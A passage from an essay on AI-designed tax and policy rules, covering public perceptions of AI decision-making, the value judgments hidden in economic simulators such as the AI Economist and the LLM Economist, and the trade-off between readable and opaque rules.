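| Rating | AI decides | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say (input) | −0.49 (r = 0.25) | −0.26 (r = 0.13) |
| The process was fair and appropriate (throughput) | −0.35 (r = 0.15) | No reliable difference |
| The process would achieve its goals (output) | −0.22 (r = 0.11) | No reliable difference |
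| Acceptance of the decision (output) | −0.35 (r = 0.15) | No reliable difference |

These effects are small. The effect size r runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and even the largest effect here accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings. The politicians' average rating for giving citizens a say was low, at 1.90 out of 5.

Starke and Lünich expected people to think the AI would be better at achieving the EU's goals, but found the opposite. All the participants saw the same pie chart of the budget, yet they judged the spending as less effective when an AI had chosen it. The description never explained what the AI was supposed to optimize for, so participants could not react to a particular objective. A parliament considering an AI-designed tax would presumably want to discuss that objective.

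*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) surveyed a larger and more representative sample of 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and officials made the final decision in both cases. People rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for giving citizens a say, a standardised effect of 0.12. There was no reliable difference in how fair the process seemed, whether people expected it to work, or whether they accepted the decision. The fairness estimate was precise enough to make a gap much larger than a tenth of a point unlikely.

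A citizens' council gives citizens an unusually large say, so AI's lower rating on that measure may have little to do with AI. Opinions about wind power also mattered much more than who chose the sites. Their standardised association with accepting the decision was 0.63, while the effect of using AI was about 0.02. People might likewise judge an AI-designed tax schedule mostly by whether they like high taxes. The article appeared in 2026, but the survey was conducted in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed in either direction since then.

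Enthusiasm for AI decision-making also varies by occupation, which averages can hide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2020 survey covering 142 countries in which enthusiasm was highest among business and government executives, at 47 percent, compared with 35 percent among manufacturing and service workers. The people most likely to introduce an AI policy designer may therefore overestimate how welcome it would be.

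A general question about legitimacy can hide the difference between trusting a government and feeling a loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment with 1,201 people in Britain, measured the two separately. The trust questions covered whether a government makes quick and good decisions, and the control questions covered whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. Without contradicting herself, a taxpayer could rate an efficient, AI-run ministry highly on trust and still feel that nobody she can vote out is setting her taxes.

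### Trust in a fixed result

Losing is a better test of legitimacy than winning, because people rarely object to a procedure that gives them what they want. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 paid online workers in the United States vote on proposals such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Beforehand, about half had talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen independently of the interview, saw a display of other people's predicted positions on each proposal and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. The experiment was set up so that every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

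Among people who had not done the interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied), with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 1.01. They also understood the decision better, by 0.77, but their willingness to go along with it rose by only 0.34 (interval 0.04 to 0.64). The display did not measurably change their opinions of the proposals, so persuasion does not explain why they found the result more acceptable.

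The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it also appeared to weaken the display's effect on trust. Fulay and colleagues estimate that the effect was smaller by 0.53 among people who had done the interview, leaving it at about 0.18. They suggest that these people felt more invested and so took defeat worse. The estimated reduction is imprecise, but a ministry that consults people at length and then ignores them should probably expect a similar reaction.

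Follow-up interviews showed a weakness in relying on the vote alone. One participant complained that "because the majority of people supported this" isn't a reason, and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Another said she would honour a decision she disliked, but would still feel free to protest and write letters. Both participants could accept an equal vote as binding, although the first evidently also wanted some assurance about results.

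The experiment did not test an AI-designed rule. AI interviewed people, predicted their positions and selected parts of their recordings. All the participants read that an AI had generated the proposals, so there was no comparison with proposals by humans. The votes also did not determine the result. The researchers made everyone lose by choosing which profiles to display so that the majority appeared to be on the other side. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a majority against it, and opponents saw a majority in favor.

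This was a sensible way to study losing, but it also shows why perceived legitimacy can't establish whether a rule is legitimate. The display increased people's trust in a result that their votes could not have changed. One participant who had not seen it suspected, more accurately, that the system was rigged. In the EU budget experiment, people made the opposite mistake and rated the budget's expected results lower in some cases, even though the budget was the same in all of them.

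Perceptions still matter in all three theories, but for different reasons. If taxpayers reject an AI-designed schedule and start hiding income, its results get worse, and an instrumentalist has to count that against the schedule. Christiano wants citizens to be able to see that they really have an equal say, and they can't see that in an invented majority, however convincing it looks. Estlund asks what reasonable people could accept, and a sample's reaction to a page of text is weak evidence of that. A ministry with an unpopular AI-designed tax could give citizens more power over it or present it better, and a survey might show the same improvement either way.

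## Which value judgments are hidden in the simulator?

People need some idea of what a tax will do before they vote on it. For an AI-designed tax, that idea comes from the simulator, which contains assumptions about how people work, trade and respond to tax. Changing one of these assumptions can move a tax rate as much as changing a welfare weight would. But a vote on the objective doesn't cover the assumptions, and they look like questions of fact that parliament can leave to economists.

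### The top tax rate

The formula from Emmanuel Saez that economists run backwards to infer a government's values is normally used forwards, to find the best tax rate for top earners:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

As before, g is the welfare weight on top earners, and the average person's weight is 1. The term *a* is the average income in the top bracket divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the bracket's threshold. If the bracket starts at £200,000 and the average income in it is £600,000, *a* is 600/400, or 1.5. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra pound.

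Suppose the top rate is 60 percent, *e* is 0.25, and parliament raises the rate by one percentage point. The average top earner pays the extra 1 percent on £400,000, which brings in £4,000 if she changes nothing. But she now keeps 39p of each extra pound instead of 40p, a fall of 2.5 percent, so her reported income falls by a quarter of that percentage, 0.625 percent, or £3,750. The treasury loses 60 percent of that, £2,250, and comes out £1,750 ahead. At a top rate of 73 percent, the gain and the loss from another point roughly cancel out. If parliament places no value on extra money for top earners, it should raise the rate to that level and no further.

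| Elasticity (e) | Top earners' weight (g) | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

Doubling the elasticity lowers the best rate from 73 to 57 percent. So does keeping the elasticity at 0.25 and deciding that a top earner's pound counts for half as much as an average person's. The match is exact, because the formula can also be written as:

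t = 1 / (1 + a × e/(1 − g))

The elasticity *e* and the weight *g* appear only in the ratio *e*/(1 − *g*), so doubling *e* has the same effect as halving 1 − *g*. A minister who wants a rate of 57 percent but does not want to tell voters that she cares about millionaires' incomes can therefore announce a weight of zero and ask her economists to use a higher elasticity.

Economists can't just look up the right elasticity. Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal tax rates in Saez's work range from about 20 to 80 percent, depending on the elasticity. Economic theory doesn't predict whether people work less when taxes rise, since some will work more to make up the lost income. Manski concludes that economists still don't know enough about people's preferences to evaluate income taxes credibly. He points out that economists use these preferences both to predict how much people will work and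 to measure how well off they are.

The elasticity also depends on the law. If the dentist can pay herself through a company at a lower tax rate, her reported salary will fall sharply when the top rate rises, even if she sees as many patients as before. Parliament could reduce the elasticity by closing that loophole. A programmer who enters today's elasticity as fixed has assumed that parliament will leave the loophole open.

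### The AI Economist's economy

Zheng and colleagues envision the AI Economist enabling "an objective study" of how policies affect real economies. The agents in their simulator learn how to respond to taxes by trial and error, so nobody enters an elasticity. Zheng and colleagues argue that this avoids a standard problem with historical data, which can't show how people would respond to a new policy. This is a real advantage. For instance, high-earning agents learned to reduce their tax by concentrating their income in certain years, which nobody had programmed them to do.

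But the agents' responses still depend on the goals the researchers gave them. In the smaller version, four agents move around a 25-by-25 grid for ten tax years. They collect wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill level. Every action requires labour, which lowers the agent's utility. Moving or gathering takes 0.21 units of labour, trading takes 0.05, and building takes 2.1.

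Suppose an agent has 100 coins and the materials for another house, which would earn it 10 coins before a 60 percent tax. It would keep 4 coins and get back 1.5 of the 6 it paid, because the four agents share the revenue equally. Under the researchers' utility formula, gaining these 5.5 coins raises the agent's utility by about 1.9, but building the house lowers it by 2.1, so the agent is better off resting. If the researchers had set that loss at 1.8, the agent would have been better off building, and a 60 percent tax would have looked less harmful.

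The researchers chose skills and labour costs so that agents would need to be strategic and their incomes would roughly match the US distribution in 2018. That is a sensible check, but quite different labour costs could presumably produce a similar distribution if skills were different too. Labour costs are also the same for every agent, so no agent has, for example, a bad back that makes building a house harder. Low earners differ from high earners only in skill and location, and training in this economy therefore doesn't reward an AI designer for identifying people who struggle to work.

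The refund creates another problem. An agent that gets back a quarter of its own tax loses only 45 percent of its next coin at a 60 percent tax rate, while a taxpayer in a country of millions gets back practically none of her own payment. Agents that learn to take the refund into account will therefore tolerate higher rates than real people would, because the simulation has so few agents.

The simulator leaves out much of a real economy. Agents start with no coins, so nobody inherits wealth. They don't raise children, fall ill or retire, and they can't train for a better job, emigrate or hide income. The tax pays for no schools or hospitals. Zheng and colleagues say that people shouldn't apply their conclusions to any real economy and that deciding how realistic a simulation must be will require wide consultation. An omission can favour one side in a political dispute, just as the choice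 of a number can. Without inheritance, for example, the designer can't test whether taxing it would be better than taxing wages.

### Results in the simulator and with people

In the four-agent economy, the AI's tax scored 8 percent higher than the Saez tax on the objective that favours poorer agents and 12 percent higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. The comparison was reasonably fair to Saez, since the researchers used whichever elasticity made his formula perform best. In a much simpler economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the AI's tax was almost the same as the formula's.

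Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because it depends on the welfare function and on which responses the agents can make. His survey also describes a later system trained in a simulated economy calibrated to US data, with up to 1,000 households. Its tax policy produced nineteen times as much output per person as the 2022 US federal income tax did in the same simulator. Economists wouldn't expect a change in tax rates to have such a large effect, so calibrating a simulator to real data evidently isn't enough to make its predictions believable.

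The AI Economist's taxes also changed with the map. In one set of tests, water divided the world into a half with wood and stone and a half with only stone. The tax that the AI found for equality times productivity had lower rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on incomes below 84 when the two most skilled agents lived in the richer half, and higher rates when they lived in the poorer half. Whether high earners should face a higher rate than low earners is a long-standing political question, and in these tests the answer depended on how the researchers had laid out the map.

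The shape of the tax schedule also differed between versions of the project. The schedule the team publicised in 2020 had high top rates and lower rates on middle incomes. In the four-agent economy of the 2021 paper, the highest rates fell on the middle brackets, between 39 and 160 coins. Tacchetti and colleagues reported the rates of up to 80 percent on lower earners, and they call that schedule regressive and unlikely to be politically acceptable.

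A high marginal rate on low incomes doesn't necessarily make poor people poorer. Suppose a tax takes 80 percent of everyone's first £10,000 of earnings and everyone receives a payment of £9,000. Someone who earns £10,000 pays £8,000 and ends up £1,000 better off than with no tax. The 2021 schedule moved more money away from the most skilled agent than the other taxes did. But the person in this example keeps only 20p of each pound she earns, and many people would object to that whatever her final income. The simulated agents don't feel cheated out of their wages, so this objection had no effect on the tax the AI designed.

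In 2020 Zheng and colleagues tested an AI-designed tax schedule on people in the United States. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play a simplified version of the game for real money. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 100 people took part and behaved much as the AI agents had, which suggested that the system could in principle influence real economic activity. The team itself reported more mixed results. The AI's schedule did better than the Saez tax on welfare weighted towards low earners, but was only competitive with it on the trade-off between equality and productivity, and people produced less than the AI agents had.

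Tacchetti and colleagues, including David Parkes, who also worked on the AI Economist, later called the results "somewhat equivocal". The lower productivity should concern any finance ministry. If real taxpayers produce less than the simulated ones, the tax will raise less than the ministry promised, and some people will receive less than planned.

### Simulated people made from language models

The LLM Economist replaces agents that only collect coins with language models that play particular people. Karten and colleagues drew each worker's skill from a distribution fitted to US census data, then gave the model an age, a gender, an occupation and a short biography. One describes a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success and that the government spends money inefficiently.

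Anyone can read these biographies, which makes them much easier to challenge than a labour cost of 2.1. A teachers' union could object that the simulated teacher is nothing like its members. But the biographies also contain political opinions, and in one version of the simulation those opinions affect welfare directly. The language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with her taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. Language models also chose the size of this penalty, so that being one tax bracket away from what a worker wanted would halve her utility.

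Suppose a simulated entrepreneur and teacher have the same income and a utility of 100 each. A reform would lower the entrepreneur's utility by 2 and raise the teacher's by 5. The AI policy designer would accept the reform if the entrepreneur's biography made him easy-going, but reject it if the biography made him resent the new tax rate, because he would then lose another 50. Resentment arguably should count, since people who hate a tax do suffer from it. But a government that counted it would reward citizens for being hard to please, and a parliament should decide whether it wants that.

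The penalty also makes the results hard to interpret. With these workers, the AI's tax scored 93 percent higher than the US federal tax. Satisfying a worker who has lost half her utility to the penalty doubles her utility, so much of that gain could come from approval rather than income. The paper's abstract also claims an improvement over Saez's approach, but in its main comparisons of tax schedules, the ones based on Saez scored higher than the AI's. The best of these scored 114 percent higher than the US tax.

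One fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played all 100 workers. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the census on each characteristic separately and only approximated how the characteristics go together. A population built this way can have the right numbers of nurses and 70-year-olds but too many 70-year-old nurses.

Several studies have tested whether language models can stand in for real groups. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer questions from a US election survey as people with various characteristics. The average answers were close to the real ones, but individual answers varied too little, and ChatGPT often got the relationships between characteristics and opinions wrong. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later. In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four language models with 3,200 people from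 16 demographic groups. The models tended to make members of a group too similar, and to describe them more as outsiders would than as they describe themselves.

If simulated people vary too little, a simulation can hide the harm done by a tax or benefit change even when its average is right. Suppose a benefit cut makes single parents work two hours more a week on average. If every simulated parent works two hours more, the cut looks harmless. In the actual population, half might work six hours more while the other half, who can't find childcare, work two hours less and fall behind on the rent.

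Better information about people helps a model simulate them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a long-running social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. It was also less biased between racial and political groups than a model given only demographic descriptions. Today's models may do better. But predicting survey answers is different from predicting how many hours someone will work under an untried tax. The virtual players in Democratic AI were at least trained on the behavior of people playing the same game.

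### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they study facts. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they accept or reject a hypothesis, such as which method to use and how to classify an ambiguous result.

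Suppose the finance ministry's evidence fits elasticities of 0.25 and 0.5 equally well, and parliament has given top earners a weight of zero. If the ministry assumes 0.5 but the true value is 0.25, it will set the top rate at 57 percent when the best rate is 73 percent. Assuming top incomes keep the shape described by *a* = 1.5, this loses about 7 percent of the revenue the top bracket could have raised. The opposite mistake loses about 9 percent.

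The losses are similar in size but fall on different people. Hospitals get less money in both cases, while top earners keep more of their income when the rate is too low and less when it is too high. An economist who worries more about underfunded hospitals than about overtaxed surgeons has no clear reason to prefer one error to the other. One who worries about both will want stronger evidence before she assumes 0.25. Both can be honest in their reasoning, but they can't settle the disagreement from the data.

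A simulator contains dozens of value judgments. Leaving out tax evasion, for example, means judging that the harm from getting evasion wrong is tolerable. The people who left it out may never have realized they were making that judgment.

### Reporting results across assumptions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. A ministry could likewise publish results for several elasticities instead of picking one.

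This works fairly well for the top rate. If parliament sees that the best rate is 73 percent under one elasticity and 57 percent under the other, it can look for a rate that does reasonably well under both. A rate of 65 percent would lose only about 2 percent of the possible revenue in either case. Parliament would not see that option if an economist reported only the best rate under her preferred elasticity.

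Rawat describes a similar approach with a larger model, a climate simulator called JUSTICE. Its developers trained one policy for each of 100 ways of weighting global temperature against economic output, then reported every policy that no other policy beat on both counts. Governments could choose from that list according to how much they care about each goal. But all 100 policies came from the same model of the economy and of climate damage, so the list would be little help to a government that doubted the model.

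Varying the factual assumptions as well quickly requires a lot of computing. Eight uncertain assumptions with five possible values each give 390,625 combinations. Rawat estimates that the AI Economist's main experiments took several thousand hours of processor time, so a ministry could test only a small selection of these combinations. Someone would have to decide which assumptions matter enough to vary.

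The range of elasticities is also a choice. With a weight of zero and *a* at 1.5, elasticities from 0.1 to 3 give best rates from 87 percent down to 18, which is too wide a spread to be useful. Narrowing the range to between 0.25 and 0.5 gives a useful answer, but only because someone has excluded the studies that found higher or lower values. Rudner anticipated this kind of difficulty when he pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the evidence supports that probability and not another.

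A ministry also can't test some assumptions by varying a number. It can try five labour costs, but none of them will show what happens when people inherit houses or work for cash. For that, it would have to build another simulator. So the reply doesn't keep values out, but it does move the largest and most obvious judgments from a programmer to a parliament, which is a good reason to do it anyway.

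### What a disclosure should contain

Zheng and colleagues ask anyone who uses the AI Economist to publish a model card, a short document on what a model is for and where it might cause harm. They also think that any policy based on a simulation should rest on code that people can inspect. Both are sensible, but a citizen could find the number 2.1 in the code and have no idea that it matters. She would need more than the code to argue with the ministry:

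| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| What simulated people want, and the evidence for it | Building costs every agent 2.1 units of labour |
| What they can't do | Agents can't inherit, fall ill or hide income |
| How they respond to tax, next to estimates for real people | Total income falls by a measured amount when a flat tax rises |
| Whom they represent, with full prompts and the model's name | An entrepreneur who resents taxes, played by Llama 3.1 8B |
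| Which assumptions change the shape of the tax | High earners' rates depend on who lives near the wood |
| Every search, including those the ministry discarded | Two hundred runs with different assumptions |
| Tests on real people, including disappointing ones | Participants produced less than AI agents |
| Who approved each important assumption, and why | A named official, who can answer questions about it |

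The ministry should publish the first four assumptions before it runs the search, when nobody knows whom they will favour. Once people have seen their tax bills, it will be harder for them to object honestly to the assumed labour cost.

It should also translate its most important factual assumptions into moral terms. For the top rate, it could show that assuming an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.25 lowers the tax by as much as deciding that a millionaire's extra pound matters half as much as an average person's. Few members of parliament would argue with an economist about an elasticity, but most would have an opinion about how much a millionaire's extra pound matters.

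## Should AI designers be restricted to simple rules?

A finance ministry could publish everything about its simulator and still end up with a tax that nobody can read. A neural network, a program that calculates with thousands or millions of learned numbers, could take in fifty facts about a dentist and return her tax bill without giving her a rule to look up. Tacchetti and colleagues write that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent and interpretable, and that the outputs of such networks are often hard to interpret. One answer is to have the AI policy designer search only among rules that people can read.

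This has a price, which researchers can measure if they run both searches:

cost of readability = best score among all rules − best score among readable rules

The cost can't be negative if both searches find the best rule available, because every readable rule also belongs to the larger class.

A softer method allows complicated rules but charges for them. *BASIL* (2025), which describes a way to evolve short lists of if-then rules, scores each list like this:

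fitness = performance − λ × complexity

Complexity is the total number of conditions in the list, and λ is the penalty for each one. Finding a good value for λ takes trial and error. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trained a maintenance policy for bridges with a similar penalty at three strengths. The middle strength allowed heavy pruning without hurting performance. A penalty a tenth as strong brought no improvement, and one ten times as strong made the policy drastically worse.

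### Brackets and decision trees

In the AI Economist, the researchers fixed the tax brackets and the AI policy designer set only the rates. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe its taxes as approximately optimal for that design space. Their comparisons with the Saez and US taxes don't show how much the fixed brackets limited the taxes' performance, because measuring that would require another search without fixed brackets.

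Anyone can work out a tax bill from a list of brackets. But the AI designer used a neural network that could set new rates at the start of each simulated tax year. A reader could check this year's bill without knowing what would raise next year's rates. A parliament that wants a tax people can understand therefore has to adopt the rates themselves rather than the network that produces them.

A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), simplified the policy itself. It used log-linear policies, in which each input has its own weight, to decide how strict US states should be during a pandemic and how much the federal government should pay in subsidies. The weights show whether more infections lead to stricter state measures. In a simulation fitted to real data, these policies did significantly better than the policies actually used, but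 that comparison doesn't show whether they can match an opaque policy.

A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each path. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, used such trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. They estimated from official records how well each person would do in each programme, then searched for the tree that gave the best average chance of employment. A caseworker can trace a client's path through the tree, and the client can check whether the office got his age right. The researchers also removed the statistical link between sensitive characteristics, such as gender, and the facts the tree could use. They report that making the tree both readable and fair reduced its performance relatively little in this case.

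### Rules without memory

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) "deliberately hampered" the AI designer by giving it no memory, so it couldn't use anything that had happened earlier in a game. This let them draw its rule as a coloured surface. One axis shows what fraction of her coins the head player put in that round, the other shows the same for the tail players, and the colour shows how the fund is split. A player can find her position on the surface and read off what she would get. Without a memory, the designer also couldn't build up a record of any individual, which protects players' privacy.

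Players rated this rule as more transparent and predictable than the one from the AI trained on selfish players. They also rated it above the equal split, even though it's hard to think of a simpler rule. How transparent a rule feels is evidently a poor guide to how simple it is.

A later game is a much better test of how much performance is lost by keeping rules readable. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), four players share a pool of up to 200 flowers. Each round, a manager hands out flowers, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. The number returned grows by 40 percent, and the game ends if the pool runs out. The researchers trained a neural network with a memory to act as the manager and maximise what the players kept.

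They then studied what the network did. It shared more equally when the pool was fuller, and it cut off players who returned nothing, but only for a few rounds. The researchers wrote a formula that behaves in a similar way. If R is the number of flowers in the pool, each player is offered:

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (her share of everything returned last round)

Here w = (R/200)^22. When w is 1 everyone gets the same, and when it is 0 the offers depend entirely on what each player returned. The exponent of 22 came from trying many values on simulated players, and it makes w fall very quickly:

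| Flowers in the pool | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the first comparison with real players, earnings did not reliably differ between the formula and the network, but the formula shared them more equally. The researchers then trained a better network on the new data. Players earned slightly more under this network than under the formula, but the earnings were again shared less equally. Players found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

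This is the best evidence that a readable rule can replace an opaque one with little loss, but players who preferred the formula may have liked its explanation more than the rule itself. They read an explanation of how the formula worked, while players under the network read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The explanation was also vaguer than the formula. It said that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when there were a lot of flowers, which gave players little warning that an offer could fall by 70 percent when the pool dropped from 200 to 190.

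### Short programs and single sentences

Programmers can also read rules written as computer code. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had language models write auction rules as short Python functions. A search program scores each function in simulated auctions, then prompts the model for a new one, using some of the earlier attempts as examples. One of the prompts limited the function to five lines. Since the model might write a rule that rewards dishonest bids, hand-written code repairs every rule by raising the winner's price where necessary. The repair removes the incentive to bid dishonestly but can reduce revenue, because the winner sometimes can't afford the higher price and the item goes unsold.

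In a test with a known answer, the model GPT-3.5 Turbo began with a function that returned zero. After about 200 attempts it reached a formula that the economist Roger Myerson had proved to be optimal in 1981:

r(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here v is a bid, F(v) is the chance that a bidder values the item at v or less, and f(v) is how densely bidders' values cluster around v. The item goes to the bidder with the highest r, or to nobody if every r is negative. If bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100, r is 2v − 100, so a bid below £50 never wins. A reader can therefore see from one line of code that the seller will sometimes refuse to sell to people who want the item. If the item were a radio licence, the reader could object that the frequency could go unused and that revenue was the wrong objective.

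More capable models wrote the formula within one or two attempts, apparently because they already knew it. Liu and colleagues point out that such knowledge would be little help with an unsolved problem. They describe their programs' general performance as competitive with earlier methods.

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), the marketing researcher Walter Zhang proposes a stricter standard, that a shop should be able to state its whole rule for offering discounts in one sentence short enough for a sales assistant to say aloud. He tested this on data from a trial of 176,961 households, in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to a randomly chosen subset. The best three-clause rule earned 23 cents (7.5 percent) less per customer than the best opaque rule.

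The loss looks larger when compared with the gain over sending everyone the discount. The one-sentence rule gained 38 cents per customer over that baseline and the opaque rule gained 61, so the one-sentence rule gave up more than a third of the benefit of choosing customers carefully. A ministry reporting the cost of a readable tax could likewise make the percentage look smaller or larger by choosing a different baseline.

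Even one sentence can be ambiguous, and tax courts spend a good deal of time on such sentences. The winning rule targets customers who spent heavily at Christmas and not in spring, or who spent little during last year's holiday promotion. A customer who spent little both at Christmas and during the promotion gets the discount if the "or" applies to the whole sentence, as Zhang intends, but not if it applies only to the part about spring.

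AI is also getting better at writing readable rules. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) asked a language model to write rules for tasks such as predicting who has a high income. Typical sets had about 4 to 14 rules. The model's rules were wrong 22.5 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent for an older rule-learning program, when each saw only 100 examples at a time from a set of 1,200. The advantage came largely from the model's background knowledge of what the data meant. That knowledge could also bring assumptions about, say, single mothers into a benefit rule, but people could at least read the rule and look for them.

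### Readable rules and fitted explanations

A ministry might prefer to keep a tax set by an opaque model and explain it afterwards, by training a second, simpler model to imitate the first and showing taxpayers the imitation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against doing this for high-stakes decisions. If the simpler model matched the opaque one perfectly, the ministry would not need the opaque one, so an explanation simple enough to be useful must be wrong about some cases.

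Suppose the imitation predicts 95 percent of tax bills correctly in a country with 30 million taxpayers. The other 1.5 million people get an explanation that implies the wrong bill. Some of the rest may get a false explanation too, because the imitation can calculate the right bill from different factors than the network used. The dentist might read that her bill rose because she earned more, when the network had raised it because of her postcode.

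Rudin also denied that making a model readable usually makes it much less accurate. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and income. Many different models may fit the data almost equally well, and there is a good chance that one of them is readable.

Zhang adds a reason to look for that model directly, showing that a sentence learned from the data earns more than one fitted to the opaque rule. The fitted sentence has to use its few clauses to copy the opaque rule's choices, including those that hardly affect profit. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) proposes reducing this problem by focusing the imitation on the situations that matter most, and gives a mathematical limit on how much worse the simple policy can perform. Anyone who then uses the simple policy to make the decisions has a readable rule,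 so Rudin's objection no longer applies, however opaque the original model.

Her critics have several replies. Zachary Lipton, another computer scientist, pointed out that a decision tree can grow so large that it is harder to follow than a small neural network, so banning networks doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the alternative. Sandra Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a person often needs to know only what would have changed the decision. "You would have got the loan with £2,000 more income" can be exactly true of an opaque model. That helps someone who wants a loan, but a parliament has to vote on the rule for everyone. Tacchetti and colleagues think there may be a fundamental trade-off between the power of these systems and their transparency.

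The measurements so far support Rudin's view for economic rules. But the flower game had only four players, and the discount was worth $10. A benefit system has to deal with illness, children, rent and irregular work at once, and nobody has measured how much worse a readable rule would perform there than a complex one.

### Why those rates?

If the imaginary parliament allows any whole-number rate from 0 to 60 percent in each of seven tax brackets, the AI policy designer can choose from 61⁷ schedules, or about 3 trillion. A taxpayer could read any of them in a minute and still not know why the ministry chose it over the rest.

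Zhang writes that in his approach "the explanation is the algorithm". The algorithm shows what the rule does, but not why someone who shops at Christmas but not in spring should pay $10 less than another customer. Myerson's formula is better in this respect because someone who accepts his assumptions about bidders, and agrees that the seller should maximise revenue, can follow his proof that no other rule would raise more. The tax schedule, with its drop from 44 to 41 percent at the top, is supported only by the simulator's results.

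Readable tax rules help members of parliament see that the rate drops for the richest people and ask about it. If a neural network calculated every tax bill separately, they might not notice the drop. The former central banker Paul Tucker holds that legislators must understand what they delegate, and a list of seven rates would give them part of that understanding.

### Unlike people under the same rule

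A simple rule ignores most differences between people, and so may overlook those who most need help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a version of this for rules that allocate places by predicted performance. For every simple rule of this kind, there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and fairer to a disadvantaged group.

Suppose a government has a few places on a training scheme and wants to give them to people who will complete it. Graduates with work experience have an 80 percent chance of completing it and those without have a 40 percent chance, whatever their background. Half of the graduates from rich districts have experience, but only a quarter of those from poor districts do. A rule that looks only at degrees treats all graduates the same. If the government instead offered places first to experienced graduates from poor districts,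 more people would complete the scheme and more of them would come from poor districts.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other, more troubling result is that a simple rule can give a government a reason to discriminate. If the government knows about both degrees and experience, it gains nothing by asking where someone lives. If it knows only about degrees, district becomes informative, because graduates from rich districts have a 60 percent chance of completing the scheme on average and those from poor districts have a 50 percent chance. Discriminating by district would push even experienced graduates from poor districts to the back of the queue.

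The proof shows that a fairer complex rule exists, but not that an AI told to maximise completion rates would find it, or that anyone would notice if the AI found a less fair one. Parliament could also forbid the use of districts. But the result does show that a simple rule isn't fair merely because it treats everyone the same.

### Gaming and loopholes

People can also plan around a rule they can read. Suppose the 44 percent bracket in the imaginary country runs from £100,000 to £200,000, with 41 percent above that. A surgeon who earns £200,000 a year could delay some of her fees, so that she earns £100,000 one year and £300,000 the next. Over the two years, £100,000 moves from the 44 percent bracket to the 41 percent one, which saves her £3,000. The AI Economist's agents learned tricks of this kind on their own.

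An opaque tax would make this harder to work out, but mainly for people who can't afford advice. A large firm could submit thousands of hypothetical tax returns to the ministry's online calculator and see which ones produced a low bill. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that mechanisms learned by AI aren't guaranteed to withstand strategic participants, and that someone could probably train an AI to exploit one. A member of parliament can find the surgeon's trick before the vote if the tax schedule is readable.

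Loopholes in complicated laws have stayed hidden for years. From about 2000 to 2020, companies avoided billions of dollars in tax with a scheme called the Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich, which combined provisions from several countries' laws. For *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a prototype to look for such schemes. They translated a selection of tax and company laws into formal rules and included a language model to help users add more. A search program then tried ways for an American company to set up subsidiaries abroad and license a patent to them.

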